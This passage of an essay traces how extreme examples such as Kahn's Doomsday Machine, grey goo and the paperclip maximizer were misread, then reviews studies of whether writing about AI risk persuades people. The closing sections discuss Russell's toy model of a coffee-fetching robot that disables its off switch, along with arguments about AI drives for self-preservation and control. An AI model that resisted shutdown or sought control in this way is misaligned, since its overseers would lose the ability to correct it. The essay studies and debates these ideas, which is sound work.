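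Some invented numbers show how a more reliable deterrent can still have a higher expected death toll. Suppose an ordinary deterrent has a 1 in 50 chance of failing over some period, and the resulting war would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 2 million lives. A Doomsday Machine that is ten times as reliable has a 1 in 500 chance of failing, but its failure would kill everybody, about 3 billion people in 1960, so the expected loss is 6 million. The machine would have to be thirty times as reliable to match the ordinary deterrent's expected loss, even without counting the generations that would never be born.

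Kahn had once hesitated to discuss the idea because he feared that "some colonel" would issue an official requirement for the device. The same worry about information hazards later led Yudkowsky to delete the basilisk post. Kahn published anyway, and was surprised to find that everyone thought the machine unacceptable. He argued that neither superpower would build one, for the political reason that both had too much to lose. In the same part of the book, he worried that other countries might become rich and technically advanced while remaining "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

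### How Kahn became Dr. Strangelove

The book sold 30,000 copies and outraged many reviewers. James R. Newman, an editor of Scientific American, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered in print whether Kahn really existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) compared Newman's charge of "bloodthirsty irrationality" with the physicist Ralph Lapp's classification of Kahn as a "disarmamentor", and concluded that Lapp was probably closer to the truth.

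Time's *fy for Doomsday* took the machine literally. It said Kahn discussed the weapon's political uses "as calmly as if it were a bug killer" but gave few technical details, then reported that a physicist, W. H. Clark, had supplied some in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Time found it especially disturbing that such bombs would be fairly simple and cheap. This reading missed Kahn's argument, which used the machine to exaggerate a policy, but it had some basis. Daniel Ellsberg recalls in *Omnicide* that Kahn, his former RAND colleague, believed he could design such a device and that engineers could produce it within ten years.

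Much of the hostility to Kahn's book had nothing to do with the Doomsday Machine. The physicist Rudolf Peierls (1961) didn't mention the machine in *Agonising Misappraisal*, his review for the Spectator. He attacked Kahn's claim that, with enough planning and civil defence, the United States could in some circumstances tolerate the loss of its major cities and perhaps 20 million casualties. Kahn had assumed that government would keep working and that industry would shrink only in proportion to its surviving resources. He had also calculated the effects of radiation, physical destruction and casualties separately, then admitted to "some doubts" about their combined effect. Peierls thought any layman would start by picturing them together. Kahn meant these estimates seriously, so they were a fairer target than the machine, and his belief that most survivors could lead normal and happy lives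 would have shocked people even without the caricature.

Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, complained that many critics did not dispute his views but argued that nobody should have written such a book. He compared them to ancient kings who punished messengers for bad news. He wrote that nobody expects a surgery textbook to caption a picture "a particularly deplorable tumor", and that if everyday language about nuclear war was jarring, that was a reason to use it. When a critic asked for a humane language instead of a mathematical one, Kahn (1961) replied in *On Thermonuclear War* that both were necessary and neither was sufficient.

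*Dr. Strangelove* came out in January 1964. Its director, Stanley Kubrick, had read Kahn's book and met him to discuss it. In the film, a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has installed a Doomsday Machine that a single explosion will set off. The president's science adviser, a former Nazi named Dr. Strangelove, points out that a deterrent is useless if its owners keep it secret, as the Soviets have. In Kahn's version, the enemy knows about the machine, and one stray bomb would not be enough to trigger it.

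Kubrick took lines from the book almost word for word. Kahn titled a table of casualties "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", and a general in the film speaks of two "admittedly regrettable, but nevertheless, distinguishable" outcomes. Kubrick also kept Kahn's conclusion about the Doomsday Machine. *Thinking Big* (Washington Examiner, 2009) points out that Strangelove tells the president he studied such a machine through the "Bland Corporation" and found that it was "not a practical deterrent". An attentive viewer would hear Kahn's own verdict, but from a very untrustworthy character.

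Sources disagree about how closely Dr. Strangelove was based on Kahn. *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (Wang, 2014) says that insiders saw the character as a parody of him. Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022) denies that he was the model, partly because he was so much larger than the actor Peter Sellers, and names the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and the physicist Edward Teller instead. It adds that Kahn did not advocate the Doomsday Machine, which people often forget. Kahn liked the film and jokingly asked Kubrick whether he was owed a royalty. Kubrick replied, "It doesn't work that way," not realizing that Kahn was joking.

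By July 1965 Kahn was commonly identified with Dr. Strangelove. The New York Review of Books opened its review of *On Escalation*, his next major book on strategy, by declaring that he was Dr. Strangelove and "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine", then conceded that he might not be a monster after all. Kahn still insisted that he did not advocate the things he described. The Doomsday Machine reappears in the book, priced at $10 billion to $100 billion, and Kahn dismisses it as impractical. The reviewer found him more cautious than before and missed "the old gusto".

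The literal reading of the machine outlived Kahn. Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*, a 2005 review of a book about Kahn, presented the machine as his most notorious concept and "the ultimate extension" of mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that peace depends on each side's ability to annihilate the other. It also described Kahn as more at home with that doctrine than with the policy before it, although he had used the machine to ridicule the doctrine.

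Kahn's reputation clearly suffered, but damage to his field is harder to find. StrategyPage's *Book Review* reports that he left RAND in 1961 largely because his book had made him a star, founded the Hudson Institute the same year and did well there. According to The New York Review of Books, his careless vocabulary and naive politics had made it easy for critics to dismiss a sharp analysis. Kahn feared that outrage would drive specialists into secret discussions and leave the public less informed. But strategists kept publishing, using a vocabulary that Kahn had helped create.

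### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, introduced grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines called assemblers that would build things atom by atom. Marvin Minsky, who had imagined a computer taking over the Earth to solve the Riemann hypothesis, wrote the foreword and later supervised Drexler's doctorate. The idea of assemblers was both promising and frightening because they could build almost anything, including more assemblers.

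Drexler illustrated how fast such copying could go with a single replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. If it copied itself in 1,000 seconds and the number kept doubling at that rate, ten hours would allow 36 doublings and produce 2³⁶ replicators, or more than 68 billion. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, since going from a ton to the mass of the Earth takes only about 72 more doublings, or 20 hours. Drexler added that the bottle would have run out of chemicals long before then, so the passage was as much about the limits of growth as about its speed.

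Grey goo itself comes seven chapters later and takes up two paragraphs and a note. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat almost anything, that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but he chose the name to emphasise that machines able to wipe out life might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". Being better at competing for resources would not make them valuable.

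Drexler's point that something can succeed without having worth is very close to Bostrom's later point, made with the paperclips, that something can be intelligent without having good aims. But Drexler's replicators are not intelligent, so they could not plan a takeover or hide their intentions. Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip maximizer, which fills space with tiny molecular structures, is roughly grey goo directed by a brilliant mind.

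More people met the idea elsewhere than read the two paragraphs. The magazine Omni brought it to a mass audience in November 1986. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He treated grey goo as a real danger that could begin with a laboratory accident, and urged scientists to give up the most hazardous lines of research. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), the hero tries to stop a swarm of self-copying machines before they evolve beyond control.

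Drexler had supposed that somebody would design replicators able to live off the natural world. As the story spread, popular versions supposed instead that ordinary nanomachines might acquire this ability by accident. The second story is more frightening, since any laboratory making nanomachines could cause the disaster. It is also much less plausible, because a machine that works only on special chemicals in a bottle is no more likely to start consuming forests than a car is to start running on grass.

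The Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to look into the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology. Newspapers reported that he feared grey goo. He wrote in 2004 that he had never used the expression and that self-replicating robots devouring the planet belonged in science fiction. The Royal Society concluded in a report published on 29 July that year that self-replicating machines lay too far in the future to concern regulators.

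### Drexler takes it back

Drexler had retreated a few weeks earlier. In June 2004 he told the journal Nature, "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'." The same month, he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, announced a paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The paper argued that nobody needs to build anything resembling a runaway replicator, because a self-copying machine that finds its own energy and raw materials is complicated and inefficient. It said a desktop-sized factory, with specialised machines fixed in place and connected by conveyor belts, would do the same work better. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory but could not move around on its own.

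Drexler had described factories of this kind in his technical book *Nanosystems* in 1992, so the correction had been available for twelve years while the grey goo idea spread. He did not withdraw the idea entirely. The paper removed the industrial reason to build a replicator, but someone could still build one as a weapon. He came to regard arms control as a far greater issue than stray "nanobugs".

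Drexler thought the term "grey goo" had inspired public fears that interfered with research on ordinary nanotechnology, which has nothing to do with self-replication. Between 2001 and 2003 he had argued in print with his main opponent, Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry and held that basic physical principles made assemblers impossible. Each accused the other of harming the public image of nanotechnology and endangering support for it. In his last contribution, Smalley complained that Drexler and the people around him had scared children.

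These complaints are weak evidence, since both men were trying to win a dispute. Governments kept increasing spending on nanoscience throughout the scare. Drexler's own programme did lose ground, and in *Radical Abundance* (2013) he argued that the word "nanotechnology" had shifted towards small-scale materials and away from the atom-by-atom manufacturing he had meant. But Smalley's argument that assemblers could not work gave chemists enough reason to avoid them, even without grey goo. Grey goo may have given them another reason to keep their distance from Drexler, but it is impossible to say how much difference that made.

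### The paperclip beside them

| | Doomsday Machine | Grey goo | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who introduced it, and why | Kahn in 1960, to discredit automatic annihilation as a deterrent | Drexler in 1986, to show that machines able to outcompete life need not be worth anything | Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 2003; Bostrom used it to show that human motives are a poor guide to artificial ones |
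| Who took it literally | Time; readers who thought Kahn was proposing it | Joy; novelists and newspapers | Headline writers; critics who object that nobody would build one |
| What the author did | Defended his method and kept calling the machine undesirable | Regretted the name and published a safer design | Bostrom kept using it and added detail; editors in Yudkowsky's circle renamed it the squiggle maximizer |
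| Evidence of damage | Clear for Kahn's reputation, slight for his field | Complaints from both sides of a quarrel; spending on nanoscience grew | Ridicule from critics, while the field grew from Bostrom's "maybe six people" in 2014 |

The three cases look similar in the first two rows. Each author used an extreme example to make a general point, and Drexler and Bostrom both spent only a few lines on theirs. But the misreadings differ. Readers accused Kahn of recommending his machine, as they later accused Roko of recommending his scenario. Bostrom's readers, like Drexler's, instead mistook an illustration for a forecast.

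The paperclip maximizer also differs from the earlier examples in how the danger would arise. Someone would have to order a Doomsday Machine, and Kahn could explain why no sensible government would. Drexler's original grey goo also needed a designer. The paperclip disaster requires only that people build a very capable machine for good reasons and get its goal wrong. Saying that nobody would want such a machine is therefore a good answer to Kahn's critics but not to Bostrom.

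Ellsberg is less reassuring than Kahn. He argues that the United States and Russia each have a real Doomsday Machine, made up of missiles, warning systems, war plans and trained people. In 1961 the American military chiefs expected their plans to kill about 600 million people. They did not know about nuclear winter, first described in 1983, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and destroys harvests. Ellsberg believes it would have starved nearly everyone alive. Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and Ellsberg's machine does not have the automatic firing that Kahn objected to most. But Ellsberg stresses that nobody set out to acquire it. If he is right, Kahn correctly predicted that no one would build the caricature but missed the danger that countries would end up with something like it unintentionally.

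Physics also helped advance the earlier debates. When Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, who studies medical uses of nanotechnology, calculated limits on how quickly replicators could consume the living world. One is that faster replicators give off more heat, which makes them easier to detect. The paperclip debate still has no comparable calculation.

Drexler could give up self-replicating nanomachines because his desktop factory offered another way to get their benefits. He later tried the same approach with AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report he wrote at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, he argued that people could obtain superintelligent abilities from many separate services, each with a limited task, without building a single agent with its own goals. These services are the closest equivalent to the desktop factory in the paperclip debate, but they are a less attractive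 substitute. A factory is no less useful because it cannot feed itself in the wild, whereas customers may well pay more for an AI that can be left to pursue a goal on its own.

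## Do vivid examples persuade people or put them off?

Drexler and Smalley each accused the other of frightening the public about nanotechnology, but neither had measured how frightened the public was. Researchers have begun to measure how writing about AI risk affects opinions. They have given essays, headlines and short arguments to ordinary people and experts, and compared their opinions before and after, or with those of people who read something else. No published experiment appears to have tested the paperclip maximizer on its own, so the evidence on whether it persuades anyone is indirect.

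People who disagree about vivid examples are often talking about different effects. An example may help people remember an idea, make them worry more, change how much they trust the person using it, or lead them to support some action, and each can happen without the others. Someone who read Bostrom's Salon interview in 2014 could have remembered the paperclips for years as a joke, while worrying no more about AI than before and thinking less of Bostrom.

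### An essay with paperclips in it

The nearest thing to a test of the example is *AI Persuasion Experiment*, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 22 September 2016. He asked readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the bylines, and 67 per cent of readers said they had no idea who had written their essay.

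*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reported that concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and that about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. All four essays raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, and the experiment found no significant difference between them.

One of the four essays, by Lyle Cantor, included a parable about a paperclip maximizer. Its effect faded more over the month than the others' did, which Alexander attributed to noise. Even if the fading was real, the parable may not have caused it. Cantor estimated that his essay was only a fifth as long as the others, and readers complained that it was dry, academic and too reliant on famous names.

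One reader did object to the paperclips. Cantor had anticipated that people would expect the machine to realise how stupid its goal was, and asked them why they thought so. The reader had grown up on science fiction and didn't expect this, so she felt patronised and stopped reading. Cantor replied that he had assumed the vast majority of readers would have that objection. He had some reason to assume this about people outside this audience, since critics such as Leonard did think a clever machine would know better. The example will add little for readers who never thought so.

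Alexander's other results support the same conclusion. On average, his respondents rated the likelihood that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile at 6.4 out of 10 before reading and 6.8 afterwards. They were more doubtful about timing, giving 5.7 to human-level AI arriving before 2100 and 4.8 to such an AI becoming superintelligent within a year. The paperclip example doesn't address either timing question, so a reader could fully accept it and keep these doubts.

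The respondents were unusual in that only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate, and 60 per cent said they knew it at least fairly well. They also liked Alexander's writing, and one commenter suspected that some had raised their scores out of politeness. Alexander had tried to limit this by asking only half of them for a score beforehand, so that the rest had no earlier score to raise. The two halves gave similar results. According to another commenter, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second a month later, so more than a third dropped out.

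### Short arguments, headlines and a lecture

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, presented arguments for AI risk to a less prepared audience. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument in short steps. One of them, "competent non-aligned agents", is the paperclip argument without the paperclip example. In this argument, very capable AIs pursue goals at odds with human welfare and end up controlling the future.

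For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Nathan Young and his co-author showed arguments that AI is risky to about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each respondent estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, then estimated it again. In the main poll, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 points from 24 per cent. If those shares apply to all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in fifteen.

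As a control, the pollsters also included a paragraph saying that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and presented it as an argument that AI threatens humanity. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates but third from the top for being "compelling". A commenter pointed out that respondents may have been sensible to call it compelling, because it is a decent argument about music. Either way, people's ratings of how compelling they find an argument are a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds.

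The arguments that raised people's estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about new kinds of agent, including the bare version of the paperclip argument, did almost as well. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the order could easily change with another sample. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter noticed that it gave the experts' estimate of the risk as around 5 per cent, and many respondents had already given a higher figure. In an earlier round, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The pollsters called the exercise "small and scrappy".

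Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, worked with a far larger sample. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, presenting AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about the harm AI already does or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

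Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, a complaint that Swoboda and colleagues had also found unsupported. They found no consistent sign of it. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction, and continued to do so after reading about catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

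These headlines warn of a danger without telling a story, so the experiments are better evidence about alarm than about vividness. They also didn't measure effects on institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence about individuals but leaves open whether extinction talk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A government office could neglect present harms even if the public stayed just as worried about them.

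People who spent an hour on the subject did not change their minds much more often than people who read one short argument in the AI Impacts poll. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin put the common objections to him on stage. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reported that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved from the middle range to the next one up. The average rose by only about six points. Sixty-one per cent gave the same answer both times, close to the 65 per cent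 in the AI Impacts poll.

The newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to use the objections, though two people are too few to establish a pattern. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, so everyone who answered the second survey knew which result he hoped for.

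### What experts object to

In a 2022 pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from authors at leading conferences, how much they liked and agreed with each of eight introductions to AI safety and how informative they found it. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* came first, and *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, came last. The researchers preferred technical pieces written for them by others in their field. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and they asked for evidence and realism instead of speculation.

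The paperclip maximizer is philosophical, speculative and frightening, so it should do badly with these researchers. But Gates and Burns did not measure whether any text changed the researchers' minds. As commenters objected, Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so they may have come first because they avoided the contentious part. A text unrelated to AI risk could also have come first in this comparison.

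Conversation may persuade people more than reading does. Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that, five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This result is self-reported and has no comparison group, and a lasting effect does not necessarily mean more worry.

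Three years after the pilot, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to comparing a story with an argument. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and randomly assigned each one of four short readings. These were a sober piece by Stuart Russell; a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay, which had helped to spread the fear of grey goo; and, as a control, a news story that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction.

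None of the readings significantly changed what the experts believed, though they found Russell's piece the most plausible. Field also collected objections to the readings, including one to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, so the survey could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). It could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

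Field also asked how well the experts knew the theory behind the paperclip example. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which is too low by Field's own figures.) Even so, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many accepted something like the idea without knowing the term well.

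Among experts who did not know the term, 41 per cent thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 29 per cent of those who knew it. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But worry about AI could also lead people to read the research. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the AI safety fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so including them would by itself produce part of the pattern.

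One of Field's explanations for the experts' unfamiliarity is that the public often meets "cartoonish versions" of the concerns, such as *The Terminator*. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask people where their picture of AI risk came from. At least one respondent did mention films when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, naming the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

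Many experts know the arguments well and still disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract premises and conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of conversations with scientists and technologists. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk. When they paired the optimists' conclusions with the pessimists', the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect.

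For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that personal AI assistants will filter out attempts at manipulation, much as spam filters do, and that no company will keep a decisive lead for long. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. The paperclip example explains why a machine might have a bad goal, which is not what they disagree about. Alexander's readers had also doubted how fast AI would improve more than whether it would be hostile.

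Koçak and colleagues describe what the guests said in public, which may differ from what persuaded them. They did not study the effect on listeners. They had two human coders check the models' output for thirty speakers.

On the evidence so far, how much people already know about AI risk may matter more than whether they are experts. The Harvard newcomers' views shifted most, and Alexander's readers with only a little knowledge shifted by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 overall, though he did not think that difference meant much. Experts and the public may also start with different estimates of the risk. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that put the median estimate of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent, while Americans in the AI Impacts poll gave a median of 11 per cent to a similar question. But nobody has given both groups the same text under the same conditions,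 so no one knows whether a vivid example works better on one than on the other.

### Does worry lead to action?

At Harvard, 93 per cent of respondents agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 per cent agreed afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent. However, agreeing with such a statement commits respondents to nothing, and overall agreement could not rise much from 93 per cent. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on ratings of risk.

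Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied more directly which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Over two days in October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages four at a time, from a set of 18 on six themes, and asked which was the most and which the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk did slightly better, ranking fourth.

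The method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks the messages by preference but cannot show that the ones about extinction failed to move anybody. It also does not measure what people did later. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure on AI policy and favours campaigning on everyday harms.

One message in the test told a short story about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real. It performed so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme, mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that tangible risks work better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling", but one message can't show that, because the story may have been a bad one. They also suggest psychological reasons why extinction doesn't worry people much, such as that people avoid thinking about death and pay more attention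 to what affects their own lives. They concede that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

Experiments on other topics support the idea that people need a personal connection. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which people write a story with an AI about their own lives after some event. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a 14-month wait for a specialist because the government had cut science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a ready-made story about the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

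Writing about their own lives, rather than reading the ready-made story, made the risk feel closer to people by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for policies was also higher, by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on the less polarising topic, but they had also replaced their two policy questions with seven more sensitive ones, which may account for part of the difference.

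The ready-made stories are better evidence about examples like the paperclip maximizer, because both are the same for every reader. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the stories' effect compared with unrelated writing. They made the risk feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, but they barely changed support for policies (about −0.06 and +0.13).

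These findings may not carry over to AI, and the experiments compared stories with other stories, not with abstract arguments. If closeness makes stories more persuasive, though, the paperclip maximizer is at a disadvantage, because Bostrom chose a goal remote from anything people care about.

### Memory and trust

The table sorts the studies by the effects they can speak to.

| Study | Who took part | What it measured | Effect it bears on |
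|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Blog readers, most of whom knew the debate | Concern at once and a month later | Worry |
| Gates and Burns | 28 machine-learning researchers | Liking, agreement, informativeness | None directly; comments touch on trust |
| *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* | 97 AI researchers | Their own report of a lasting effect on beliefs | Possibly worry |
| *What happens if you present 500 people* | About 570 Americans | Estimated chance of disaster | Worry |
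| Field | 111 AI experts | Knowledge of terms; beliefs before and after reading | Worry; knowledge of terms is a distant relative of memory |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and UK | Ratings of AI's capabilities, likely outcomes and impact | Worry |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | Estimated chance of disaster; agreement that it is a priority | Worry; support for action |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Which messages they found most and least compelling | Support for action |
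| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 1,901 people, on topics other than AI risk | How close a risk felt; support for policies | Something near worry; support for action |
| Koçak and colleagues | Podcast guests | The structure of their arguments | None |

The paperclip example's greatest strength should be that people remember it, but nobody has measured whether they do. Twenty years of jokes suggest that they do, but not how many could explain what the example means. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study of the stories people tell about AI, quotes one academic who praised the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's book but warned that being easy to talk about does not make a risk the greatest one. Field could have tested what the example teaches by asking experts whether they knew both the paperclip maximizer and "instrumental convergence". If many knew only the first, that would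 suggest the example had spread without the idea it was meant to illustrate.

Alexander's experiment incidentally produced some evidence about memory. He hoped to repeat the survey after a year, when readers would have forgotten which essay they had read and could no longer raise their scores to please him, but two of them told him they would remember.

There is even less evidence about trust. Alexander deliberately excluded it from his experiment by hiding the authors' names. The researchers in Gates's study wanted to hear from AI researchers, which is the closest these studies come to evidence about whom people believe. A commenter on Gates's study suspected that researchers find the same sentence deep when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger, and proposed giving people identical texts under different names. Gates agreed that status seemed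 important but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to test it.

A similar experiment on the public would be cheap. Half the participants would read the argument about competent non-aligned agents as AI Impacts wrote it, and half would read it with a paperclip factory added. A month later, the experimenters would ask both groups what they remembered, how worried they were, what they thought of the writer and which policies they supported. They would need about 400 people per version to reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi had in each group of their smallest experiment.

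## Were realistic stories of catastrophe received any better?

Nobody has tested the paperclip maximizer against a more realistic example, but people who worry about AI have been trying out replacements for years. Some are shorter and more familiar, while others are long and detailed, with dates, companies and an account of how people die.

### King Midas and the coffee robot

Stuart Russell, whose textbook passed on Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis, likes to start from the myth of King Midas. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell describing a robot that has the wrong objective and "pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind." This is an outer alignment failure, explained through a story that most readers know and hardly anyone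 could mistake for a forecast.

Russell also proposes a remedy, a robot whose only purpose is to make a person happy but which starts out unsure what she wants and treats her words and actions as evidence. Such a robot has a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −30. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 8 − 6, or 2. If it announces the plan and leaves the switch alone, she stops the plan when it is bad and allows it when it is good, so the expected value rises to 8. The gain depends on the robot's doubt and on her ability to recognise a bad plan. Conn reports that Russell and his colleagues showed that a robot with a fixed objective disables its switch.

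Russell set this out in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. Scott Alexander wrote in a review that it made the risk from superintelligence "not sound weird", whereas Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been "unabashedly a weird book". He could imagine his mother nodding along to Russell's. Russell kept the strange ideas but did not dwell on them. He began with social media and self-driving cars, argued that such systems do what people tell them rather than what people want, and extended the point to superintelligent machines. His usual example is Robbie, a robot butler who shops and books appointments for a woman called Harriet.

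The respectable version of the argument had drawbacks. Alexander noted that Russell defended a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, one without sudden leaps in ability or swarms of nanobots. Russell also relied on fears about present-day AI, such as deepfakes, that Alexander thought the press had exaggerated. A reader who later decided that the fears about deepfakes were exaggerated might trust the rest of the book less.

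The Midas myth is still in use. Toby Walsh, who ranked the paperclip scenario the second least probable of five, discusses the Midas problem in his book *God AI*. In the extract published as *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), the trouble starts with a poorly thought-out prompt, as it does in most retellings of the paperclip story. The Midas story therefore leaves readers with the same wrong idea, that a better-worded wish would solve everything.

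Russell's other example concerns the off switch. A robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In 2019 he used this example in an argument with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun had posted on Facebook an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do". A LessWrong member preserved the argument that followed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

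Russell described a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human intervenes with probability *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that the model contains no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

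LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot stops caring about its survival once it has delivered the coffee.
- People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would keep a way of adding new terms to the objective.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

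Yann LeCun thought Stuart Russell's argument about a coffee-fetching robot mattered only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines and yet give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". This more ordinary example met much the same objection that Steven Pinker had made to the paperclip maximizer a year earlier.

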